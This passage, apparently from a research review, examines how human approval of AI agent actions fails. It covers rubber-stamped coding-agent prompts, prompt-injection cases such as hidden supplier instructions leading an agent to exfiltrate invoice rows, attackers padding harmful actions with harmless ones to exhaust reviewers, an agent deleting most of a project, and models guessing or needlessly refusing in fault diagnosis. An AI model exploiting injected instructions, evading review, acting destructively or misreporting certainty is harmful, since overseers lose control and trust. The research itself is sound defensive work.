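The testers did worse despite having more relevant experience and facing more obvious danger, so neither expertise nor severity can explain the difference. The stakes can't explain it either, because neither study put real files or money at risk.

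Reviewers are probably much more likely to miss an action they should refuse when such actions are rare. Yan's participants met one every two or three prompts, while a tester might answer 50 prompts without meeting one. People searching images also miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare.

The preparation may also have helped. Five of Yan's eight questions described an assistant doing something the user had not asked for, such as buying an optional add-on or looking through financial accounts. These questions closely matched six of the seven overreaching actions, and participants approved those six 32 percent of the time. The seventh was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants approved. That call was also the most useful and least harmful of the seven, so the difference is only weak evidence that the preparation helped.

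Anthropic's testers also had a program to work on, whereas Yan's participants only had to supervise. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that users of agents must pursue their own goal while checking whether each step is safe. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of 303 people using agents that attackers had turned against them, identified "task-focused tunneling" as one reason people fail to notice deception.

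A third experiment helps to separate the effect of the prompt's wording from the other differences. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers, who had no other task, to make 12 decisions each about an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. The volunteers approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, which gave only a short description of the action, and 24 percent with the fullest and best-organised prompt.

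Better prompts therefore made a large difference, but even with poor ones these volunteers refused 45 percent of unsafe requests, more than three times the share in Anthropic's trial. Comparisons across studies are rough, but wording seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. The rarity of dangerous requests and the competing work probably explain much of the rest, though none of the three studies varied these conditions separately. A developer using a coding agent has a task to finish and seldom sees a dangerous command, so Anthropic's trial is probably the better guide to everyday performance, even if its exact percentage doesn't apply.

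### Prompts that careful readers cannot judge

Hossain and colleagues designed many of their unsafe requests to look harmless when read on their own. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the raw invoice rows into a file. It then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the tool is permitted and the file name is unremarkable, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains raw invoice rows.

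Each volunteer saw only one of four kinds of prompt. Adding the exact details of the action to a short description reduced unsafe approvals from 55 to 43 percent. Also showing the user's original instruction and a log of the agent's earlier steps reduced them to 33 percent. The fourth kind contained the same facts as the log but linked them in a statement of what the action would do, for example that it would send a file built from raw invoice rows. Unsafe approvals fell to 24 percent with this version, though the difference between the last two versions could be due to chance.

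The final version of the prompt roughly doubled the median decision time, from 16 seconds with the conventional prompt to 33 seconds. At those speeds, fifty prompts would take about 14 minutes with the conventional prompt and 28 with the final version. The volunteers also refused slightly more of the safe requests and rated both detailed prompts as considerably harder work. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, and with 20 people per group the exact percentages are uncertain, but approvals fell at every step as the prompts improved.

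Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* that most approval prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line. Products offer more informative displays, such as a before-and-after comparison of a file, mostly for file edits and not for shell commands, which make up most of the prompts.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt did not give enough information for a sound decision. Some reports fall into both groups.

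One of the reproduced prompts came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after a user asked it to replace one word in one file. The prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result, all joined by punctuation that only a programmer could follow. It also included an option to stop asking for approval of `sed -i`, a command that can rewrite any file the agent can change. The edit was harmless, but a user who chose that option to avoid reading another such script would have let Codex use the command on other files without asking.

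Short commands can hide even more, because the prompt does not show the code they run. `python3 setup.py` runs whatever code is in the file setup.py. `cargo build` turns source code written in the language Rust into a working program, but if the project relies on a package that an attacker has altered, the same command can also read the user's secret login key. Even a rested, attentive expert could not detect this from the prompt alone. The user would also have to inspect the files behind the command, and doing that for every prompt would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

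Like accident reports, the 290 reports cannot show how common these failures are, and many describe a weakness that had not yet harmed anyone. User review was rarely the only problem. The AI model contributed to the problem in 168 of the reports, and the software that runs its commands contributed in 218.

### Why people approve, and why they switch prompts off

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about such decisions and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent skim them and 21 percent approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, and recruiting through professional networks and online forums may have attracted people with strong views, so the true level of care is probably lower.

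About 77 percent of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 percent said they do so when a request is unexpected. Nurses use similar judgement when they run to some alarms and leave others. This strategy is sensible as long as dangerous requests look different from the rest. It fails with `cargo build`, which looks routine even when it is dangerous.

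Several interviewees said they approved requests because they were short of time. One complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which cancelled out the speed they wanted from the agent. Another had three hours to deliver a piece of work and did not intend to read anything. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. A tool that learns from past answers could therefore turn a week of hurried approvals into a permanent permission.

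Reviewers also cannot always tell whether an agent has complied with a refusal. One interviewee refused several requests while using Codex to fix a fault, and the agent eventually stopped asking and tried a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach was consistent with the earlier refusals.

People who switch prompts off often have a practical reason. Some products run shell commands in a sandbox, which limits the files a command can touch. Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes also block ordinary work, such as running a project's tests, and the product then prompts the user for approval to run the command outside the sandbox. After enough of these requests, users disable the sandbox. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

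## How do AI agents perform when alerts multiply or data fail?

An AI agent can choose the wrong cause, overlook important evidence, or give a definite answer when the data do not support one, even though it does not tire as a person does.

Most tests of these failures come from cloud computing. A large online service consists of many small programs, known as microservices, which call one another and share machines. If one machine runs short of memory, the programs on it slow down, and so do those that depend on them. One fault can therefore set off many alerts, as the failed pump did in the refinery. Researchers can also cause faults deliberately in a test system, then check an agent's answer against the known cause.

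The agent works from three kinds of records, which engineers call telemetry. Metrics are measurements over time, such as memory use. Logs are messages that programs write as they run. Traces follow a request from program to program and show how long each call took.

### The OpenRCA scores

Several of these studies test agents on Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025), a set of 335 failures from three business systems labelled Bank, Telecom and Market. The agent gets a question in plain English and half an hour of telemetry. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, put the telemetry from one such half-hour at about 2 gigabytes, far more than a model can read at once.

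The question asks for some combination of the component that failed, the reason it failed and the time the failure started, accurate to within a minute. An answer counts only if every requested item is correct. If an agent had a 75 percent chance of getting each item right and its errors were independent, it would solve about 42 percent of the cases that ask for all three (0.75³).

The table shows how scores have risen since the test appeared. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* page lists only one model. RCAFlow turns troubleshooting documents into fixed workflows, and EviRCA prepares the evidence before the model receives it. The percentages for GPT-5.2 and RCAFlow combine the separate results that Gopal and Krishnan give for each system.

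| Method | Model | Failures solved |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's original agent, January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's original agent, 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 22% |
| Entry on LLM Stats | Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.9% |
| RCAFlow | DeepSeek-V3 | 39% |
| EviRCA | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.9% |

These methods did not all receive the same help. RCAFlow uses a file of rules matching symptoms to faults, and without it solves only about 12 percent. The table also omits the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better.

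Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) warn in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* that a combined score can hide large differences between systems. EviRCA solved 62.7 percent of the Telecom failures but only 29.7 percent of those in Market, where many cases involve two faults at once.

Longer investigations do not reliably help. Hugging Face reports that on ITBench-AA, another test of incident diagnosis, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 steps and scored 30 percent, while the much cheaper Gemma 4 31B averaged 58 steps and scored 37 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47 percent. An agent loses marks on this test if it names the true cause but also lists symptoms. This penalty is fair because an operator facing an alert flood already has a list of symptoms.

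Agents can look much better in small trials. In *ARGUS*, Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) connected an unnamed commercial model to a live cloud system and injected ten faults. The agent named the right cause every time, but ten trials are too few to rule out a true success rate as low as about 69 percent. The six on-call engineers they interviewed trusted its diagnoses but doubted the fixes it recommended.

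### More alerts, worse answers

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models reason about alerts without requiring them to handle raw data. Ordinary software first turned the telemetry into alerts, all from a single known fault. The model received the alerts and a map of the dependencies between programs and machines, then gave three ranked guesses at the faulty component and the type of fault.

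The researchers ran 48,000 diagnoses with six open models: Llama 3.2 and 3.3, two sizes of Qwen 3, Command R+ and a version of DeepSeek-R1. At best, the first guess named both the correct component and the correct fault type in 31 percent of cases on a system with 24 parts, and in 3.5 percent on one with 60. Random guessing would have scored 2 percent and 0.1 percent.

The researchers then withheld one kind of alert at a time. Without metric alerts, the models usually found the faulty component 7 to 15 percentage points less often. Without log alerts, they identified the type of fault up to 13 points less often. Most models improved without trace alerts. Their share of fully correct guesses rose by up to about 7 points, and they were up to 28 points more likely to describe the fault as following a route that existed in the system.

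The trace alerts, which described calls between programs, were numerous and noisy. Models concentrated on these calls and overlooked other connections, such as two programs sharing a machine. This is good evidence that surplus alerts can harm agents as well as operators. Operators run out of time to read the alerts, but these models had read all of them and gave too much weight to the wrong ones.

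The researchers also sorted the models' mistakes into 16 types. GPT-5 labelled 3,073 of the diagnoses, and two of the researchers agreed closely when they checked a sample of 30 labels. The average diagnosis contained about five types of mistake.

| Group | Typical mistakes | How common |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | Inventing evidence, relying on weak evidence, reversing the order of events, claiming an unsupported cause | The most common on average |
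| Specific to diagnosis | Misreading a metric, blaming the component that reported the symptom | Similar across models |
| Procedural | Repeating steps, keeping a belief that later evidence contradicts | Varied most between models |

Four mistakes were associated with the largest drops in accuracy: settling on one explanation too early, repeating steps without progress, picking evidence arbitrarily, and failing to revise a belief. A model that made one of these mistakes was at least 45 percent less likely to be right. People make some of the same mistakes, as FirstEnergy's operators did when they kept trusting their alarm system after it had gone silent.

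This correlation may not be causal, because a hard case could cause both the mistake and the wrong answer. The models were small or old by late 2026 standards, so their accuracy is a poor guide to what the strongest models can do.

Giving models more freedom to investigate did not generally help, and it made the smallest one, Llama 3.2, much less accurate. Its three guesses included the faulty component 31 percent of the time when it received all the information at once, 23 percent when it looked information up step by step, and 5 percent when it had to write a plan first. Three components picked at random would have included the faulty one 30 percent of the time.

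### The evidence was there

Gopal and Krishnan examined the errors of a stronger model, GPT-5.2. After software extracted the abnormal readings, the model solved 12 of 70 cases from one installation of the Market system. They then gave the model the correct answers and asked it to trace the evidence for each.

The faulty component had at least one abnormal reading in 69 of the 70 cases, and in 65 it had one within a minute of the true start, so missing data can explain few of the failures. However, a model that already knows the answer can argue for it from weak evidence, so the exercise probably makes the cause look clearer than it was.

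An instruction in the prompt to prefer whichever abnormality began first caused much of the poor performance. The instruction works for the refinery pump, where the earliest alarms come from the pump. In OpenRCA, it drew the model towards the very start of the half-hour, when no injected fault can begin. Gopal and Krishnan suggest that the first readings were often still abnormal because of the previous fault.

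On a second Market installation, deleting that instruction raised solved cases from 11 to 19 out of 78, and the typical error in the start time fell from 700 seconds to 34. This was a single run without a significance test, but the change in timing is large and fits the explanation. An alarm left over from last week could mislead an agent in a plant in the same way.

Knowledge specific to this kind of installation helped even more. Gopal and Krishnan had the model derive rules from its failures on the first installation, such as which readings distinguish one kind of fault from another. With these rules, it solved 28 of the 78 cases on the second installation, up from 11 without them, a statistically significant gain. The two installations share the same layout and types of fault, so the result does not show that the rules would work on an installation where these differ.

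General advice to the model seems to help less. In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which several agents share the work. They found that rewording the prompts did not remove the most common failures, but richer messages between the agents cut communication failures by up to 15 percentage points.

### Separating evidence from judgement

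Microsoft's original agent writes small programs to search the raw telemetry, reads the results and repeats this until it reaches an answer, so it must find and interpret the evidence at the same time. *EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) separates these tasks. Ordinary software compares each measurement with its normal behaviour that day and writes a short "evidence card" for each abnormality, listing the component, the start time and the possible reasons. The model receives only these cards and a few read-only tools for looking up details.

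One Telecom case shows how this works. The question asked why something had failed between 04:00 and 04:30, and the software produced six cards:

- two databases with brief spikes in connections at about 04:01 to 04:03
- two slow containers (isolated packages that each run one program)
- two machines with high processor load

A measure of the whole service's health dropped at 04:19, so the model ruled out the database spikes, which had occurred too early to be the cause. One container was much slower than the rest, and its processor load had been extreme since 04:19. Another container on the same machine was healthy, which ruled out the machine. The model correctly identified a processor fault in the slow container as the cause.

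Wang and colleagues ran both methods with the same two models. The token and time figures are for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes, and their number largely determines the cost.

| | Microsoft's original agent | EviRCA |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 13.1% | 43.9% |
| Solved with Qwen 3.7 Plus | 13.4% | 40.6% |
| Tokens per case | 1.2 to 1.5 million | 48,000 to 102,000 |
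| Time per case | 577 to 685 seconds | 32 to 182 seconds |

Preparing the evidence helps partly because the model never handles the raw numbers, so it has fewer chances to invent or misread one. The software also produces the same cards every time. It can combine related alerts, writing one card for a machine when several of its containers slow down together.

The format of the traces may explain why two studies seem to disagree about their value. Riddell and colleagues found that models often did better without trace alerts, but EviRCA's score on Telecom fell by 45 percentage points when Wang and colleagues removed the traces. EviRCA picks out the calls that failed or were unusually slow and links them to the machines they ran on, whereas the models Riddell and colleagues tested had to do that themselves. The studies also used different models and systems, so the format is only a likely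 explanation.

In another comparison, the same models solved at most 15.2 percent of cases, even though they received only measurements that engineers had chosen in advance as useful for diagnosis.

Preparing the evidence does not always help much. Gopal and Krishnan also prepared it, but without their fault rules GPT-5.2 solved 79 of the 335 failures, compared with 74 for Microsoft's agent using the same model. Their misleading instruction about the earliest abnormality may have reduced the gain. EviRCA also relies on a hand-written description of each system, including which kinds of fault fit which readings, and that description may explain part of its advantage.

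Most of EviRCA's remaining errors were in judgement. Among failed cases with a single fault, the software had missed the true component in 22.5 percent. In another 35 percent, the model was given the right component but chose another with a stronger symptom. Most of the rest involved the wrong reason or the wrong chain of events. Both models failed on between 81 and 87 percent of the cases that either failed on, so swapping one for the other would achieve little, though a much stronger model might do better.

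### Right answers without enough evidence

An agent can also name the right cause by luck. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes investigations in which the agent identified the faulty component and the cause without collecting the evidence to support them. According to *DataTrace* (2026), OpenRCA 2.0, which also checks the chain of causes, found that a large share of correct identifications lacked such support.

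Coding agents do this too, but they can usually test whether their work succeeds. *Diviner* (2026) points out that diagnosis in a live system has no such test and that some incidents never get a definite explanation. A model that reviews its own answer without new evidence can become less accurate. An overseer who sees only the final diagnosis cannot tell a well-supported answer from a lucky guess, and the agent that guessed is more likely to be wrong next time.

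### When the data cannot settle the question

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested whether models recognise when the available data are insufficient to answer a question. It used records of simulated AI agents at work rather than cloud or plant telemetry, but the problem is the same.

In each simulated task, a chain of programs had to update one record, such as a customer order. The researchers made one program select the wrong record. Nothing looked wrong until several steps later, when the system updated that record and a final check failed. A model then had to identify the step that introduced the mistake.

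With the complete history, all five models almost always recognised that something had failed. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found the faulty step in 97.2 percent of cases, GPT-5.5 in 90.3 percent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 84.7 percent and Qwen 3.7 Max in 33.8 percent.

The researchers then cut the history down to the types of fields that common monitoring standards record. The models still detected almost every failure but found its source in at most 0.5 percent of cases. In nearly all the others, they instead named the step where the damage became visible.

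For the hardest part of the test, Zhu and Pu created pairs of failures with different sources and hid the details that distinguished them. The models received the same text for both failures in a pair, so any definite answer was a guess. They were told to reply "insufficient evidence" if the data did not support a single source.

No model gave a valid definite answer when the researchers hid most of the history, but the results were very different when they hid only the deciding details. The table shows how often each model guessed and how often it refused to answer a question that had an answer. In the second version of the prompt, the model had to rule out alternative sources before answering.

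| Model | Guessed, basic prompt | Guessed, second prompt | Needless refusals, basic prompt | Needless refusals, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% | 24.3% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The models held back when given short histories, but several answered confidently when given long histories that lacked only the decisive information. This is the most important result for alarm floods, because an agent in a flood has a great deal of data, but the one instrument that could settle the question may have failed.

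The second prompt helped three of the models but made GPT-5.6 Sol refuse about a third of the questions it could have answered. An agent that refuses that often would send many more decisions to its overseer. Claude Opus 5 did well on both measures, at least on this test.

The scenarios were artificial, and nearly all used the same kind of fault. On records of real failures from three public agent systems, the same five models found the decisive step in only 9.6 to 24.3 percent of cases, so the high scores with complete histories do not carry over to messier data. The test was also easier than handling frozen or false readings, which come unmarked, because a marker showed where the researchers had hidden something.

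Models also guess outside diagnosis. Zhu and Pu cite AbstentionBench, which tested 20 leading models and found persistent failures to abstain on questions with unknown answers, false premises or outdated information. This is only indirect evidence about alarms, since a model that guesses on such questions could still abstain when diagnosing a plant fault.

Designers can build some caution into the agent. ARGUS must write "Unknown" when it has no evidence for a value, and its software rejects a final report until the agent has collected a minimum set of evidence for that type of alert. When a search finds nothing, the prompt includes the words "none available" to make the gap explicit. The agent could find the causes of all ten faults in its trial, so the trial does not show how well these measures work when the cause cannot be found.

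### Process, instrument or data path?

A strange reading in a plant can mean that the process has changed, that the instrument is faulty, or that something corrupted the number on its way to the screen. Each cause calls for a different response. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (Klymenko, 2026) compares how well small language models and conventional statistical detectors distinguish these causes, using 260 simulated incidents in a tank and a heated vessel.

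The detectors were right in 90 percent of the incidents. Given the same evidence without the detectors' verdict, the best of four models was right in 59 percent and the worst in 47 percent. Given only the raw readings, the models were right in between 5 and 41 percent. The table gives the number of correct answers for each true cause.

| Who decided | Process change (of 60) | Instrument fault (of 100) | Corrupted data (of 100) |
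|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors | 54 | 80 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, from evidence | 38 | 87 | 29 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, from evidence | 55 | 61 | 20 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, from raw readings | 55 | 43 | 9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, from raw readings | 0 | 98 | 0 |

Llama diagnosed an instrument fault in 258 of the 260 incidents, so its 98 correct diagnoses of instrument faults are weak evidence that it could recognise them. The models were particularly poor at recognising corrupted data, which they usually blamed on the instrument. An agent that made this mistake in a plant might send a technician to replace a healthy sensor while the fault in the data link continued.

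The comparison somewhat favours the detectors because the incidents came from the synthetic benchmark published with them, and Klymenko included only events they had detected. The models were also small enough to run on one graphics card, so the results do not show how well the strongest models would do.

In the arrangement Klymenko prefers, detectors identify the cause of an incident and a model explains it. Software checks that each explanation names the detectors' cause and uses only numbers from the evidence, and 1,296 of 1,300 explanations passed. These checks stop the model from adding its own errors, but they don't catch the detectors' errors. The detectors were wrong in 26 of the incidents, and every accepted explanation of those incidents repeated the wrong cause in fluent prose.

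### A frozen sensor and twelve alerts

These problems can combine in the distillation column. Suppose 100 cubic metres flow into the column every hour, with 40 leaving at the top and 60 at the bottom. A single outlet pipe at the bottom feeds the heater and two pumps, one in use and one on standby. The level sensor at the bottom sticks at 52 percent.

The stuck reading is slightly above the 50 percent target, so the automatic controller keeps opening the outlet valve. The flow from the bottom rises to an average of 75 cubic metres an hour, and the column loses 15 cubic metres an hour more than it receives. If the bottom held 5 cubic metres when the sensor stuck, it is empty after 20 minutes. The low-level alarm never sounds, and then the pump runs dry and twelve alerts arrive in four minutes.

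| Minute | Alerts |
|---|---|
| 1 | Low pump pressure, low outlet flow, low pump motor current |
| 2 | High pump vibration, pump stopped, low flow to the next unit |
| 3 | Low pressure at the standby pump, standby pump stopped |
| 4 | Low flow to the heater, high heater temperature, high temperature at the column bottom, heater shut down |

An agent might well conclude that something has blocked the outlet pipe. The level reading shows plenty of liquid in the column, yet both pumps and the heater are short of it, and a blockage would explain all twelve alerts. The agent would ask permission to have someone clear the pipe. That person would find no blockage, and the controller would empty the column again once the pumps restarted.

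The flow records would show the mistake. For 20 minutes before the first alert, 115 cubic metres an hour left the column and only 100 entered, so the level must have fallen, but the sensor showed no change. If the pipe were blocked, at least one cubic metre a minute would collect at the bottom after the pumps stopped, and the level should climb by about 10 percentage points a minute. A reading still at 52 percent fits neither a blocked pipe nor an empty column, so the sensor is probably at fault.

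None of the twelve alerts is about the level sensor, so an agent that looks for the earliest or strongest abnormality will start with the pump. Software that prepares the evidence could make this worse. EviRCA's first stage looks for measurements outside their normal range, and a level of 52 percent is normal. It also discards measurements that barely change all day, as does the software Gopal and Krishnan used. Discarding them is reasonable in a cloud system, where many measurements never change, but a plant would need a separate check for suspiciously steady readings.

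A strong model might well find the fault if it retrieved the flow records. None of these studies tested a strong model on a frozen sensor during an alert flood, so we don't know how often it would retrieve them. If the flow records were missing and the pumps had only just stopped, the correct answer would be that the data fit both a blocked pipe and an empty column, and that someone should read the gauge on the column.

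## How do agents and overseers fail together?

When an agent's data cannot settle a question, the agent can ask a person. This works less well when one fault confuses many agents at once, because they all ask the same few people. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at dark traffic lights and waited for remote staff to answer them.

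### The San Francisco power cut

A Waymo car asks for approval in a similar way to a coding agent. It treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and usually drives on by itself, but sometimes it first asks a remote worker to confirm that it can cross and waits for the reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment.

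The sequence below comes from a filing that Waymo (2026) made to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its taxi service.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark, and the cars cross them without notable problems |
| About 15:00 | Waymo's own facilities lose power, and it starts returning cars to the depot |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise well above normal, and replies slow down |
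| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the removal of its cars |

City officials remember the trouble starting sooner. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, told a hearing that problems with the cars began "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Many cars stopped more than once, so accounts of more than 1,500 stalled cars overstate the number. Some of the stops were due to ordinary congestion rather than dark traffic lights. After more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. The cars also crossed dark traffic lights more than 7,000 times that day, so most crossings went well.

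The stopped Waymo cars still delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo said the surge in requests had also slowed the hotline, so the same backlog delayed both the cars and the people trying to report them.

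Waymo later said it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). It has not published how many requests arrived that evening, how long the cars waited or how many assistants were working. The timing fits Waymo's explanation that a backlog caused the stops, but outsiders cannot check how many it caused.

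Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The available evidence seems to support this view, since each car that stopped and requested help was working as designed, and the trouble came from so many doing so at once.

### Why requests peak at the worst moment

A small remote staff can serve a large fleet on ordinary days because different cars need help at different times. During a power cut, many cars need help at once for the same reason.

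Suppose 20 people supervise 300 agents, and each request takes one minute to answer. On a normal day, each agent asks for help about once an hour, so about five requests arrive each minute and the staff can handle 20. Then a fault makes every agent need an answer after every five minutes of work. The staff still answer 20 requests a minute, so each agent gets one answer every 15 minutes. It works for five minutes and waits for the other ten, so about 200 of the 300 agents are stopped at any moment.

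Stopped agents can then create more requests for help. Stationary cars cause congestion, which puts other cars in unusual situations. If the agents in the example now need help after every two minutes of work, each one waits 13 minutes, and 260 are stopped. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noticed that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if remote staff treat each car as a separate case.

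The same fault can also damage the connection between agents and staff. The outage took down mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's filing does not mention lost connections, so it is unclear whether they contributed to the stops.

*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling AI agents, treats escalation as a queue and compares the expected wait with how long somebody could still easily undo the action. If the wait is longer, asking a person provides no real protection, so the framework requires the system to refuse the action. Refusal is a good default for deleting files, because the files will still be there an hour later, but a poor one for a car in the middle of a junction or a distillation column whose level keeps falling while the agent waits.

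*Queue & AI* (2026) shows that adding an agent relieves an overloaded operator only if reviewing the agent's work and repairing the errors that slip through take less human time than doing the work by hand. Suppose 12 alarms arrive in ten minutes and each takes an operator one minute to handle, so the operator falls two minutes behind. An agent takes over, and the operator spends 15 seconds reviewing each of its responses. If one response in ten contains an error that later takes five minutes to repair, the operator spends an average of 45 seconds per alarm and can keep up. If two in ten do, the average rises to 75 seconds, and the operator would have been better off without the agent. Agents probably make more errors when their data are bad, so an agent that saves time on quiet days could add to the operator's work during a flood.

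### When more requests catch fewer dangers

Waymo's staff fell behind, but an overloaded reviewer can also keep up by checking less carefully. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated the effects of this using 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, many of them deliberately ambiguous. An automatic guard scored each action for risk, allowed the low-scoring ones and escalated the rest to a simulated reviewer. Turan counted 83 of the actions as dangerous, although 52 of those only needed somebody's approval.

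The reviewer's reliability, *r*, is the chance of catching a dangerous action:

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − *C*))

Here the load is the number of reviews so far, and *C* is the number the reviewer can complete before becoming less reliable. With *C* = 25, reliability is 1.0 at 25 reviews, 0.6 at 45, and 0.2 from 65 onward.

| Reviews before decline (*C*) | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangers let through at that share | Dangers let through if everything is escalated |
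|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With *C* = 25 and every action escalated, the reviewer checks the first 25 actions perfectly, gets steadily worse over the next 40, and catches only 20 percent of the dangerous actions among the last 60. Escalating a dangerous action to a worn-out reviewer is still better than letting it run unchecked, but each harmless request pushes the dangerous ones further down the list, where the reviewer is more likely to miss them.

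An attacker could exploit a guard that escalates too many routine actions. In the simulation, when the guard escalated 88 percent of them, an attacker who hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones got it approved 40 percent of the time. When the guard escalated only 26 percent, the attack failed until the attacker added about 100 harmless actions.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not measure it. Escalating everything does worse, as expected with a reviewer who declines this steeply and a guard that can partly tell harmless actions from dangerous ones. The model also leaves out any recovery during breaks.

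The model also assumes too high a catch rate at the start. Testers in Anthropic's trial caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, which is below the model's worst case of 20 percent. The general warning about harmless requests is plausible, but 64 percent is not a sound target for a real system.

One concern in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) wrote for the Australian government, is that oversight can saturate faster than people can intervene. Such saturation is easy to overlook because, if nearly all requests are harmless, a person can approve hundreds without reading them and see nothing go wrong for weeks. The log will still show a human approval beside every action.

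### What the testers would have added to the classifier

In Anthropic's trial, the testers and the automatic classifier judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands, so the results can also be used to measure directly how much a second check adds. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The other cells in the table are calculated by subtraction.

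| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The table gives enough data to calculate a combined catch rate, which Anthropic did not publish. If a refusal by either the person or the classifier stops a command, the two together stop 943 of 1,053, or 89.6 percent. The classifier alone stops 89.0 percent, so also asking a person about every command would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

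The testers refused only 5.2 percent of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 14.6 percent of those it blocked. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of six. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large, though the evidence is weaker if many testers saw the same few commands.

Even so, related errors explain only a small part of the poor result. Ten more catches would have raised the combined rate to only 90.5 percent. The bigger problem was the testers' low overall catch rate. A reviewer who caught 60 percent of the classifier's misses would have raised the combined rate to 95.6 percent.

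The result also depends on whether the classifier or the human makes the final decision. If the classifier had only warned the testers, and they had answered exactly as they did in the trial, they would have approved 800 of the 937 commands it flagged. Together, the classifier and testers would have stopped only 137, or 13 percent. A warning would probably have made the testers more careful, so the true figure should be higher. But a system that lets a hurried person overrule a good classifier can easily be worse than the classifier alone.

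### Hard cases are hard for both

Engineers encountered related errors long before AI agents existed. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through one million tests each. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors had been unrelated. Some inputs are harder than others, and different programmers make mistakes on the same ones.

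Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to check whether an AI model tends to be wrong on the same cases as doctors before using it as a second opinion on diagnoses. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, doctors are wrong in 9.5 percent and the model in 7.5 percent. If the errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about 0.7 percent of cases (0.095 × 0.075), but the hospital finds that both are wrong in 1.5 percent, roughly twice as many. The researchers suggest rejecting a model if the ratio of actual to expected shared errors is above some limit, such as 1.2.

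That test works poorly when one of the two checkers misses almost everything. In Anthropic's trial, the classifier and the testers missed the same 110 commands, and about 100 shared misses would be expected if their errors were unrelated. The ratio is therefore 1.1, and the pair would pass. It would have passed even if the testers had caught none of the classifier's misses, because the ratio could not have gone above 1.16. Amoei and colleagues also require the model to be accurate enough on its own, and the same requirement should apply to the human reviewer.

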